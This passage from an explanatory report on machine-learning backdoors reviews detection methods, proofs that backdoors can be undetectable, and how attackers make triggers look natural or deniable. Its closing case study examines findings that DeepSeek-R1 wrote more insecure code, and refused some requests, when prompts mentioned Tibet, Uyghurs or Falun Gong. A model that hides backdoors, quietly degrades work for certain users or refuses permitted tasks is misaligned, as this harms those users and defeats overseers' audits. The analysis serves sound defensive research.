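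This does not work for networks trained from random starting weights. The neurons in a layer can end up in any order without affecting what the network does, so the same position may have a different role in each model. Huster and his co-authors solved this by sorting the weights in each block by size. On CIFAR-10 models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, sorting raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.00, and on traffic-sign models from 0.44 to 0.90.

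The method generally needs about 50 labelled models. Its AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00 on five recent TrojAI rounds, which covered images, text and simulated environments. But in round 13, where the test models and their triggers differed from those available for training, its AUC was only 0.52, hardly better than guessing. It also made confident mistakes, which cross-entropy penalizes heavily. Its cross-entropy was 1.14, whereas answering "50%" every time would have given 0.69.

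Changing the trigger does not always cause such a failure. In a separate experiment with 400 small networks trained on pictures of clothing, the researchers trained the classifier on one type of planted trigger and tested it on another. With sorted weights, its AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. However, the clean models used to train and test the classifier all came from the same training process.

Nobody knows exactly what the classifier detects. Huster and colleagues found that the average size of the weights did not separate clean from poisoned models at all, although a poisoned model might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier that used the size of each block of weights separately was right 64% of the time, so those sizes do contain some information, but the researchers could not explain why. They also suspect that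 a large model with spare capacity can hide a backdoor better. On question answering, their method worked less well on RoBERTa than on the simpler Electra and DistilBERT.

Because this method never searches for a trigger, natural triggers cannot mislead it as they mislead Neural Cleanse or ABS. In that respect, it comes closer than the other tests to distinguishing planted triggers from natural ones. But as in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, the weights may also reflect other differences in how the organisers trained the two groups. A useful check would include clean models trained on data with an accidental shortcut, such as the tagged horse pictures, because such data might change the weights much as poisoned pictures do.

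### BEAGLE: working back from captured inputs

Sometimes an investigator has both the model and pictures that caused strange errors, saved by a user who noticed the errors. Those pictures may contain the trigger. BEAGLE is a method for extracting the trigger and using it to look for similar backdoors in other models. Cheng and colleagues assume that the investigator has about ten such pictures from each attacked model, up to 100 clean ones, and a pretrained image generator.

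For a patch or a blended picture, BEAGLE reverses the formula for stamping a trigger:

$$x = \frac{x' - m \odot \delta}{1 - m}$$

For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 131, a mask value of 0.2 and a pattern brightness of 255, its original brightness must have been (131 − 51) ÷ 0.8, or 100. But the investigator knows only the 131. BEAGLE therefore starts with a rough guess at the trigger, removes it from the picture, and uses the image generator to make the result realistic. It then subtracts this cleaner picture from the captured one to improve its guess, and repeats the process. Where a solid patch has completely replaced the original pixels, the formula would divide by zero, so the generator has to fill in the gap.

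At each step, BEAGLE checks that the model classifies the restored picture correctly and that the extracted trigger also works on other clean pictures. In the researchers' tests, models classified all the restored pictures correctly, and the extracted triggers had an average attack success rate of 96%. The corresponding figures for an earlier method were 38% and 45%.

BEAGLE next groups similar triggers and summarises each group by properties such as size and position. The scanner it builds from a group penalises triggers outside the group's usual range. For instance, the patches extracted from 20 poisoned TrojAI models averaged 1,317 pixels in size, and the scanner built from them penalised patches smaller than about 1,030 pixels or larger than about 1,600.

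This reduced false positives considerably. With Neural Cleanse, they fell from 85 to 21 among 552 clean models in round 2, and from 86 to 19 among 504 in round 3. Detections of poisoned models fell less, from 85 to 76 of 92 in round 2 and from 85 to 78 of 89 in round 3. The scanner measures similarity to known attacks, so it can dismiss a small natural patch that doesn't resemble them, but a natural patch of 1,300 pixels could still cause a false positive. Similarity to known attacks is a useful clue only as long as attackers keep using the same kinds of trigger.

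Cheng and colleagues found that the patch scanner detected none of the 20 models poisoned with a warping trigger. A scanner built from colour filters detected two, and one built from captured warping attacks was about 93% accurate.

Unlike the other kinds of evidence, captured inputs can show that somebody has used a trigger, but they do not show that anyone planted it. Photographs of the stickered stop sign that fooled an unpoisoned classifier in 2017 would also look like captured attack inputs. BEAGLE assumes that most of the captured inputs exploit a backdoor and tries to reconstruct the trigger, whatever its origin.

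### Requirements, errors and failures

In the table, a miss is a poisoned model that the test labels clean. The table gives no miss or false-positive rates for STRIP and fine-pruning because Tao and colleagues tried them only on natural triggers.

| Test | What it needs | Measured error | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EX-RAY | A trigger from another scanner and a few clean pictures per class | With ABS on TrojAI: 3–11% false positives, 21–41% misses | Nearly identical classes; planted triggers that share features with the target class |
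| T-Miner | Full access to a text classifier, but no data | 1.25% of 1,100 models misclassified | Often recovers only part of the trigger |
| STRIP | Inputs with the trigger and clean pictures to blend with them | Missed less than 20% of inputs with natural patches for all classes on only 3 of 20 models | Ineffective against natural style triggers on every model tested |
| Fine-pruning | A small set of clean pictures | Natural patches as effective after pruning as before | New searches still find natural triggers |
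| Linear weight classification | About 50 labelled models with the same architecture | AUC of 0.89–1.00 on five TrojAI rounds | AUC of 0.52 when test models differed from training models |
| BEAGLE | About ten captured inputs per attacked model, clean pictures and an image generator | With Neural Cleanse on TrojAI: about 4% false positives, 12–17% misses | Patch scanner missed all 20 models with a warping trigger |

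## Why behaviour alone cannot settle the origin

Some of the errors in these tests come from small samples or rough approximations, and better methods could reduce them. But Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that even a better detector would have no reason to single out a planted trigger unless it assumed something about unpoisoned data or the attack, because the model treats the trigger like any other predictive feature.

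Researchers planted a backdoor in an ImageNet classifier by pasting computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and keeping the label "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model's answer towards "cat". Cats in hats are plausible pictures with correct labels, so it is not obvious that a detector should report them.

Their other example involves no tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball". As with the composite triggers, that label is arguably right. The hat is a better example because "cat" is clearly the wrong label for a dog in a hat.

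*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly describes triggers as features whose link to a label comes from a distorted sampling process. On this view, a planted trigger differs from a natural shortcut in how the examples got into the dataset.

### Two histories of one dataset

The hats and the tennis ball are illustrations, not a proof, but a stricter version of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose that an attacker and an honest collector would produce the same datasets with the same probabilities, and that training then follows the same procedure. Every possible model *θ* is then equally likely under both histories:

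$$P(\theta \mid \text{attacker}) = P(\theta \mid \text{honest collector})$$

A test on the finished model uses only *θ*, so each possible result is also equally likely under both histories and cannot favour either. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that detection is clearly impossible if clean and poisoned examples have the same distribution.

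Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs in ten classes, and 100 of them have a small yellow square in the corner. All 100 show horses and are labelled "horse". The files would be the same whether an attacker stamped the square on ordinary horse pictures or the pictures came from an agency that specialises in horses and marks its photographs with a yellow square.

If two developers train the same network on these files, with the same settings and the same random numbers, they get identical weights. Every test, whether it searches for triggers or classifies the weights, then gives the same result for both models.

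Seeing the training data would not help, because the files are identical too. The investigator would need evidence from outside the model about who put the squares there.

The argument requires the two histories to be equally likely to produce the data, not just capable of producing it. If attackers often produced such a dataset and honest collectors almost never did, the yellow squares would be evidence of an attack. But the investigator would have to know how often agencies mark horse pictures this way, which the model does not contain.

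Suppose instead that the 100 pictures show cars and boats but are still labelled "horse", as in the usual kind of poisoning. This could still be an accident. Review software might put a yellow square on doubtful pictures, and a faulty import script might then give them all the first label on its list. But that is a much stranger accident than an agency's logo, so the argument is strongest for attacks that leave the labels correct.

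### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Every defence relies on assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out that attackers can violate them. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat may be too large. Other defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's internal representation, which an attacker who knows this can prevent. Khaddaj and colleagues instead propose assuming that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data.

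They define strength by the effect of adding one more example. Let *g*(*k*) be a model's average margin on examples with a certain feature, after training on exactly *k* other examples that have it. The margin is the score of the label given in the data minus the highest score of any other label. The strength of the feature *φ* is

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If the average margin on pictures with a yellow square is 1.00 after training on 50 such pictures and 1.04 after training on 51, the strength at 50 is 0.04. One more picture with some sky in it would hardly change anything. The assumption is that, for the trigger *φ*ₚ and every other feature *φ* that appears in the same number of examples *p*,

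$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \ge \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

Here *α* is the share of the training data that each test model sees, and *δ* is a positive margin.

To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, usually on a random half of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much each training example raises the margin on every other one. Poisoned examples raise one another's margins because each helps the model learn the same trigger, so the method looks for a group of examples with unusually large effects on each other. Khaddaj and his co-authors prove that the best such group consists of exactly the poisoned examples if the trigger is strong enough and the estimates are accurate enough.

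Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so they ran many approximate searches and scored each example by how often it appeared in the results. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples (20% in one experiment) and trained a new model on the rest.

They tested this on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The AUC of the scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. Before the removal, the models correctly classified between 11% and 76% of the pictures with the trigger. Afterwards, they correctly classified between 83% and 85% in all eight experiments. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell slightly, from 86–87% to 83–85%.

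An older defence, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better in six of the experiments. It assumes that poisoned examples do not help a model classify clean ones. In the experiment with the most correctly labelled poison, where that assumption is doubtful, its figure for pictures with the trigger was 71%, compared with 85% for the new method.

### When a natural feature is stronger

A natural feature can be stronger than the planted one. Khaddaj and his co-authors give the example of a rare dog breed, for which each additional picture quickly improves a model's accuracy. If such pictures reinforce one another more than the poisoned ones do, the method may remove the dog pictures and leave the poisoned ones in the training data.

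The researchers reply that the stronger feature would then be a more effective trigger itself, so a defence has no reason to prefer the planted one. That is a good answer for somebody who wants a safer model, but it concedes that the method cannot show whether there was an attack, because the method looks for the strongest feature regardless of where it came from.

All eight datasets were poisoned, so the experiments do not show what happens when there is no attack. Every dataset has some strongest feature, and the method removes a fixed share of the examples, so on clean data it would remove legitimate ones. The method can help locate poisoned examples if there are any, but a high score does not prove that any exist.

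The assumption can also fail when the attacker poisons too much. In one experiment, 5% of the pictures had the trigger, and a random half of them was already enough for the models to learn it fully. Adding one more poisoned picture made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The AUC for separating poisoned from clean pictures by the trigger's effect on them was only 0.61. When the researchers trained each model on 30% of the data, the AUC rose to 0.99. But they found the cause by examining how the models responded to the poisoned pictures, and an investigator would not know which pictures those were.

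### Detecting an attack without knowing its form

The identical-data argument doesn't cover poisoned examples that differ from honest ones. Pichler and colleagues studied detectors that have to work against any attack without knowing its form in advance. In their model, a coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces some of the *N* training examples with poisoned ones. The detector has to guess whether this happened, and a random guess is wrong half the time.

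Total variation distance measures the difference between clean and poisoned examples as the largest gap between the probabilities that their two distributions give to the same event. This distance has to be at least 1 − *β*. If *β* is 0.001, some property is at least 99.9 percentage points more common in poisoned examples than in clean ones. A detector built to check for that property could easily find the attack.

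Pichler and his co-authors also give the detector far more than an investigator would have. It sees the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean examples. They nevertheless prove that, if there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than guessing in the worst case. If the number of possible examples is finite, its worst-case error rate *α* is at least

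$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2}\exp\left(\frac{-N^2}{M-N}\right)$$

where *M* is *β* times the number of possible examples, rounded down, and larger than *N*.

In the proof, an attacker draws up a secret list of *M* ordinary examples and takes all the poisoned ones from it. Anyone with the list could recognise them, because clean examples are rarely on it. To everyone else, each poisoned example looks ordinary, and the only clue is that some may appear more than once. Suppose there are a billion possible examples and *β* is 0.001, which makes *M* a million. Among 100 training examples, the chance of any repeat from the list is at most about 0.5%, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 49.5%.

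Pichler et al. count every possible arrangement of pixels and calculate that the image dataset CIFAR-10 would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images to guarantee an error rate of 10%. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is about ten examples.

They also prove that detection is possible when there are few possible examples and plenty of data. With ten possible examples, a tenth of the data poisoned and *β* at 0.001, about 27,000 training examples are enough to keep the error rate below 10%.

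The impossibility result is less damaging to practical detectors than the figure for CIFAR-10 suggests. It concerns the worst case, and the proof uses clean data in which every arrangement of pixels is equally likely, unlike in a collection of photographs. The attack in the proof also need not create a working backdoor, because it could be a secret list of ordinary, correctly labelled examples, which would teach a model no trigger.

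Pichler and his co-authors construct an effective attack in a small example of 150 two-dimensional points. The attacker knows which direction the detector measures along and shifts the poisoned points without changing the distribution of those measurements. Half the points are poisoned and the model's decision boundary moves, but the detector detects nothing. The example shows that an attacker can evade a detector they know, but it doesn't show that a single attack can evade every detector.

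The theorem imposes no limit if clean data can never contain what the attacker adds, because *β* can then be zero. In that case, a detector built with knowledge of what clean data look like would identify the attack from a single picture with a yellow square. Natural triggers undermine this exception because they show that clean data can contain patterns that work like planted ones.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

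Querying a model may not even reveal whether it has a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that somebody who controls training can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by querying the model alone. For certain networks with one hidden layer, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor even with all the weights and the training data. Both results depend on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. In the second, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

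This limit differs from the one that identical datasets create. An investigator may easily recover the yellow-square trigger and confirm that it works, yet still not know whether anyone planted it. With Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, the investigator cannot even establish that the model has a backdoor. More computing power might eventually reveal such a backdoor, but it cannot show whether someone planted the yellow squares, because the model is the same either way.

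The two limits can also occur together. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a restricted class of deep networks, backdoored and honest models are nearly indistinguishable even with unlimited computing power. It also proves that the honest models contain the same kind of weakness, although nobody can find it efficiently.

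These cryptographic results do not carry over to ordinary data poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves think that poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a recent preprint, adds an argument about reconstructing the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If an attacker can teach a model this rule through labelled examples alone, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

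Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacked models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85–93% accuracy. Under a harder rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the attacked models and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing.

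The argument assumes that the defender has representative examples with labels showing which are triggers. A defender who has only the finished model may not be able to get such labelled examples. Even a perfect reconstruction of the rule would not reveal its origin.

### How closely an attacker has to imitate honest data

Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can still work in specific scenarios, and conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the data or the attacker. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that many methods rely on triggers leaving distinctive patterns, such as unusual neuron activity or training losses, and can often identify poisoned examples. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports that clean CLIP text encoders also have trigger-like features, but that the loss around these is irregular, whereas the loss around planted ones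 forms a smooth basin. Such differences are useful evidence as long as the attacks and training methods resemble those the researchers tested.

Identical data is also a demanding condition. For a detector that knows both the clean and the poisoned distribution, Pichler and his co-authors derive a minimum error rate of

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b)$$

where *γ* is the share of poisoned examples and TV is the total variation distance between clean examples, *P*₀, and poisoned ones, *P*_b. In the invented dataset, *γN* is 100. If the distance is 0.001, even the best detector is wrong at least 45% of the time. At a distance of 0.01, the minimum falls to zero, and the formula no longer guarantees the attacker any protection. An attacker who wants this guarantee therefore has to imitate honest data very closely. A real investigator knows neither distribution exactly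 and may have only the model, so a cruder imitation may be enough in practice.

Close imitation also tends to weaken the backdoor. In two of Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, 5% of the training pictures had the trigger and a wrong label. The models classified only 11–13% of the test pictures with the trigger correctly, which is about the level of guessing. When the same share of training pictures had the trigger but kept their correct labels, with no further alterations, the models still classified 72% correctly. An attacker who wants a reliable backdoor therefore has a good reason to use wrong labels, even though they are harder to explain as an accident. Keeping the labels correct makes the attack easier to deny, but the trigger often fails.

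## What a recovered trigger shows about an attacker

An investigator who finds a trigger usually has to tell somebody whether there was an attack, even if examining the model cannot show how the trigger arose. That means finding out whether anyone tampered with the training and whether anyone has used the trigger. Either can happen without the other, and different people may be responsible for each.

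### Three histories of a football pitch

Suppose a model that sorts aerial photographs labels a military base as a "school" because the base has a football pitch, as in the TrojAI evaluators' example. Three histories could lead to the same wrong answer:

- Somebody planted the trigger by adding photographs of bases with pitches to the training data and labelling them as schools.
- The trigger is natural and nobody is using it. Most schools in the training data had playing fields and few bases did, so the model learned the association. The pitch is there because the soldiers like football.
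- The trigger is natural, but an adversary found out about it and built the pitch to hide the base.

Reese and colleagues describe both ways a trigger can arise naturally. An adversary who builds a pitch to fool the model is an attacker, but nobody attacked the training, so a search of the training records would find no tampering.

Suppose satellite photographs show that five bases acquired pitches within two months of the model's release and nobody ever plays on them. This is good evidence that somebody knew about the trigger and was using it. It is little evidence of whether somebody planted the trigger during training, because an attacker would have to build the same pitches either way, and anyone who could query the model or train a copy of it might have discovered the shortcut.

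Construction dates can narrow the possibilities. A pitch older than the model can't be a response to a weakness somebody found in that model, although they may have found the same weakness in an earlier model trained on similar photographs. An old pitch could also be part of a plan that included poisoning the data, but people build pitches for recreation much more often. If there are no suspicious pitches, the trigger may still have been planted, since an attacker can plant a trigger and wait before using it.

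### The probability that a flagged model is poisoned

A detector's report is evidence that a model was poisoned, but its strength depends on how common poisoned models are. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 models in a repository, or 1%, are poisoned. A detector that flags 90% of the poisoned models and 4% of the clean ones gives 90 correct reports and 396 false ones, so only 18.5% of the flagged models are poisoned. If it flags 10% of the clean models instead, it gives 990 false reports, and the share falls to 8.3%.

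In general,

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

where *π* is the share of poisoned models before the test (the prior), *d* is the share of poisoned models that the detector flags, and *f* is its false-positive rate.

The repository is invented, but the false-positive rates are realistic. EX-RAY's were between 3% and 11% on TrojAI models, and in nine of the programme's first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. A detection rate of 90% is generous, since EX-RAY missed at least a fifth of the poisoned TrojAI models.

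The table shows how the probability changes with the prior, still assuming that the detector catches 90% of the poisoned models.

| Share of poisoned models | Flagged model is poisoned, 4% false positives | Flagged model is poisoned, 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 18.5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 71% | 50% |
| 50% | 96% | 90% |

The last row resembles the collections of models researchers use to test detectors. ABS, for instance, was tested on 177 poisoned and 144 clean models. In a repository where attacks are rare, most of a detector's reports may be wrong, even if nearly all of them were right in such a test.

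Nobody knows what share of the models in any public repository are backdoored. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that nobody has produced solid evidence for US officials' fear that models from China contain hidden backdoors that leak users' information. That is a reason not to start with a high prior, although a well-hidden backdoor would leave no public evidence either. Facts about a particular model can justify a higher prior, for example if the downloaded file differs from the one the developer published, or if strangers could have edited the training data.

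### What a trigger's features add

Further evidence is easier to include in the form of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{poisoned} \mid E)}{P(\text{clean} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{clean})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{poisoned})}{P(E \mid \text{clean})}$$

*E* is the evidence. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the evidence is among poisoned models as among clean ones. In the first example, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.04, or 22.5. The new odds are 22.5 to 99, which is the same probability as before, 18.5%.

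A near-perfect attack success rate (ASR) should further raise the odds that someone planted the trigger. The TrojAI evaluators searched traffic-sign classifiers for patches that had the same form as the planted triggers and covered 5–15% of the sign. Except for patches that were apparently rediscovered planted triggers, none had an ASR above 80%, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack.

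That gap may be specific to those models and patches. Many of the classifiers had training that helps them resist adversarial changes, and much larger patches worked well on both clean and poisoned models. Elsewhere, the word "nobody" changed 99.43% of one clean model's answers, and colour filters changed up to 98% of another's. A planted trigger can also be weak, especially if the attacker keeps the labels correct.

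An investigator can also easily count a high ASR twice, once through the detector's flag and again as separate evidence. Suppose that 90% of flagged poisoned models have a trigger with an ASR above 95%, but that 30% of flagged clean models do too, because strong natural triggers caused the detector to flag them. The ratio of these rates is 3, which raises the probability of poisoning from 18.5% to 41%. Among all clean models, only 1.2% would have such a trigger (30% of the 4% that the detector flags), assuming the detector flags every clean model that has one. An investigator who used 1.2% instead of 30% would get a ratio of 75 and a probability of 94%.

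An arbitrary-looking trigger is limited evidence of an attacker. A yellow square that makes a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign suggests an attacker because it has nothing to do with either sign, while natural triggers often have a visible connection with the target, like antlers and deer. But some natural triggers don't, such as a copyright tag that makes a model see a horse, and a search can return an arbitrary-looking string like "zoning tapping fiennes" from any model. An odd string is more informative if it turns up without a search, for example in inputs that caused real errors.

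The payload, the output that the trigger produces, can suggest an attack if it serves somebody's interests. For example, an attacker would want a model to write a command that overwrites a system file whenever it sees a certain sentence, and ordinary training would rarely teach this. But many natural errors would also suit somebody. An army benefits if a model mistakes its base for a school, and a misread stop sign is dangerous whatever the cause. The payload's usefulness to an attacker is not evidence if the investigator chose the harmful output and then searched for a string to produce it. A long and specific payload that the model produces without being asked for it is stronger evidence, particularly if it includes a web address that somebody has registered.

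If independent models trained on the same public data share a trigger, tampering by any one developer is less likely. The trigger more likely comes from the shared data, or from the category itself if the trigger also works on models trained on other data. The shared data may still be poisoned, since somebody could have added the yellow squares before any of the developers downloaded the collection. The next step is to compare earlier copies of it. Models that started from the same pretrained weights don't count as independent, because they may have inherited the trigger from those weights. A trigger that works on only one model doesn't prove an attack, since architecture and training settings affect which shortcuts a model learns.

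Attackers who learn what investigators look for can choose triggers that look natural. Suppose that 80% of planted triggers look arbitrary and only 20% of natural ones do, so that an arbitrary look multiplies the odds of an attack by 4. If attackers adapt until only 30% of their triggers look arbitrary, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A natural look, which used to cut the odds to a quarter, now lowers them by only an eighth. An attacker could even use the football pitch, by adding many correctly labelled photographs of schools with pitches to the data, which would make the trigger partly natural and partly planted.

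### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

Most recovered triggers come from experiments in which somebody knows whether the trigger was planted. By contrast, the full training history of DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open-weight language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is not public. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security firm CrowdStrike found that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

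The firm ran the model's published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. It wrote 50 programming tasks and began each prompt with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". In most tests the instruction continued with an irrelevant detail, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The model did each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instruction, producing 250 answers per version and 30,250 in all. A second language model rated how vulnerable the code was on a scale from 1 to 5. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when compared with an analyst's ratings of 85 answers.

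When the prompt had no added detail, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The share rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes the 8.2-percentage-point difference as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline.

Tibet may account for only about half of that difference. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which relays an earlier *Washington Post* article about CrowdStrike's tests, reports that 22.8% of answers were vulnerable for an industrial control system with no location. If both figures come from the same set of tests, with 250 answers each, mentioning Tibet raised the number of vulnerable answers from 57 to 68. The formula the TrojAI evaluators used to compare two proportions gives a z-score of 1.1 for this increase, which chance could easily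 produce. The z-score against the 19% baseline is about 2.2, but one or two of 120 altered instructions should score that high by chance.

CrowdStrike reports that several details had statistically significant effects, and names Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet, but its article gives a rate for only one of them. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked a particularly bad result, though he considers the overall finding a concern. The largest published figure, 42.1% for a system run by the Islamic State, is too high to be due to chance, even if refusals left only about 100 answers to rate, but hostility to the Islamic State is not specific to China.

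The model also refused 45% of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong. It sometimes planned the code in detail in its reasoning and then replied only that it could not help. Because CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, this behaviour must come from the weights. Refusals also complicate comparisons of code quality, because if the model refuses some kinds of task more often than others, the remaining answers cover a different mixture of tasks.

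In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike combined several sensitive details in a request for a website for Uyghurs. The model built a working site but left out authentication, so anyone could open the user management page. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Sites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

### Explanations for the insecure code

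CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", so that it behaves worse in general when it sees them. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject causes bad behaviour on unrelated tasks.

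Some evidence suggests that political training affects unrelated answers. When the research institute CEIAS asked Chinese models about politically sensitive topics in other countries, DeepSeek switched to the Chinese government's messages in about a quarter of its answers and Kimi in about a third. These answers were in prose, however, and it is still a guess that political training also leads to insecure code.

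Tom's Hardware reports several other possible explanations. The flaws could be deliberate sabotage. DeepSeek might want to win the American market and so have the model do its best work for American customers, whose code was the most secure in the tests. Or the model may have learned from fewer good examples of software for places like Tibet. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that in DeepSeek's official app, a sensitive question can make R1 stop reasoning step by step, which could also make its code worse. CrowdStrike did not use the app, so someone would have to check whether the published weights behave the same way.

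Some of these explanations predict different results. If a lack of regional examples were the cause, code for other small and remote places should be just as bad, even if China has no quarrel with them. If political training were the cause, the effect should weaken when the model's censorship is reduced. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes researchers who removed much of R1's censorship by editing its weights, while largely preserving its scores on standard tests. Running CrowdStrike's tasks on such a version could help test the political explanation, but it would not show whether the developers had intended the insecure code.

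The trigger gives little support to the idea of a planted backdoor. Its words are politically meaningful, so they are not arbitrary. If all the answers that were vulnerable at baseline stayed vulnerable, mentioning the Tibetan control system made only about 10% of the remaining answers insecure (8.2 of 81 percentage points), far below the 90% or so in the four-property definition. CrowdStrike emphasises that the words make the code less secure only on average. The flaws also varied. Some answers had passwords written into the code, while others were programs that would not run and so were of no use to a hacker. A cautious saboteur might nevertheless prefer a weak and varied effect because it is easy to deny.

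CrowdStrike's explanation is that DeepSeek deliberately changed how the model treats certain words but did not intend the insecure code. This does not fit neatly into any of the three football-pitch histories. CrowdStrike has not shown that anyone exploited the insecure code.

### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the LessWrong user gersonkroiz describes a failed attempt to replicate the finding. With a colleague, gersonkroiz tried several grading methods and sets of tasks, including a long story about a water-treatment company that promotes Falun Gong. In one experiment, their grader judged about 85% of the baseline answers vulnerable, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%, so there was little room for an increase. The two had no security background and lacked many details of CrowdStrike's method, and they warn that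 their own approach may have caused the failure. Their result mainly shows that the published description is not enough to repeat the test.

Anyone trying again would also need the same version of the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. The public release of R1 gave clearly different answers from the comparison models, which were mostly Western, but the copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not.

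CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model, but that model was trained on R1's answers, so it is not an independent case. Training on another model's answers does not always pass on its political behaviour, however. Semafor describes a model that acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs even though it was trained on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had denied it.

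*What's in America's Code?*, a 2026 study by the US defence contractor Booz Allen, gave newer models a similar instruction but focused on a different trigger, a prompt indicating that the model was working for the US government. With this trigger, the number of vulnerabilities rose 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, did not change for Kimi K2.5, and fell 18% for the American model Claude Opus 4.6. It rose 20% and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5, though not necessarily in that order. These results come from a single task, building an internal console for administrators, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

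Booz Allen states that the models "did not generate backdoors". It could rate only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs, which it attributes to refusals, so its results depend even more than CrowdStrike's on the mix of answers that remained. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the study's prompts were unnatural and its evidence did not fully support its stronger claims. Booz Allen also sells AI evaluation services.

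*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, October 2026) reported another test of Qwen3-Coder, in which code for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. Together with Booz Allen's results, this makes it more plausible that stating who the user is can affect code security. But it does not replicate the finding about R1, which wrote its most secure code for American clients. Anyone who attributes both models' results to a single plan to sabotage China's opponents would have to explain why Americans got less secure code from one model and more secure code from the other.

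DeepSeek could settle part of the question by publishing its training data and instructions. It had not answered the *Washington Post*'s request for comment when Tom's Hardware published its article. In July 2026, it did not respond to Semafor's questions about censorship.

### What an incident report can state

Several accounts of these studies go further than the evidence. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, suggests in its title that the behavior may be intentional, although CrowdStrike had called deliberate training for insecure code unlikely. FDD also says that the model added vulnerabilities only after it had finished reasoning, but CrowdStrike describes that pattern only for refusals. Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* similarly goes beyond the company's own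 evidence when it warns that ordinary tools cannot catch "this level of tradecraft", because "tradecraft" implies a skilled adversary.

Even a plain list of results can contain errors. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents, and its summary is AI-generated. It lists Kimi K2.5 among the models that wrote significantly more vulnerable code for US government users, but Booz Allen had measured no change for Kimi.

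An incident report can avoid such errors by treating the trigger, its use and its origin as separate findings, each with its own evidence.

| Finding | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model has a trigger | The pattern produces the same wrong output on most new inputs, and comparable patterns do not |
| Somebody used the trigger | Inputs with the pattern appear in circumstances that chance does not explain |
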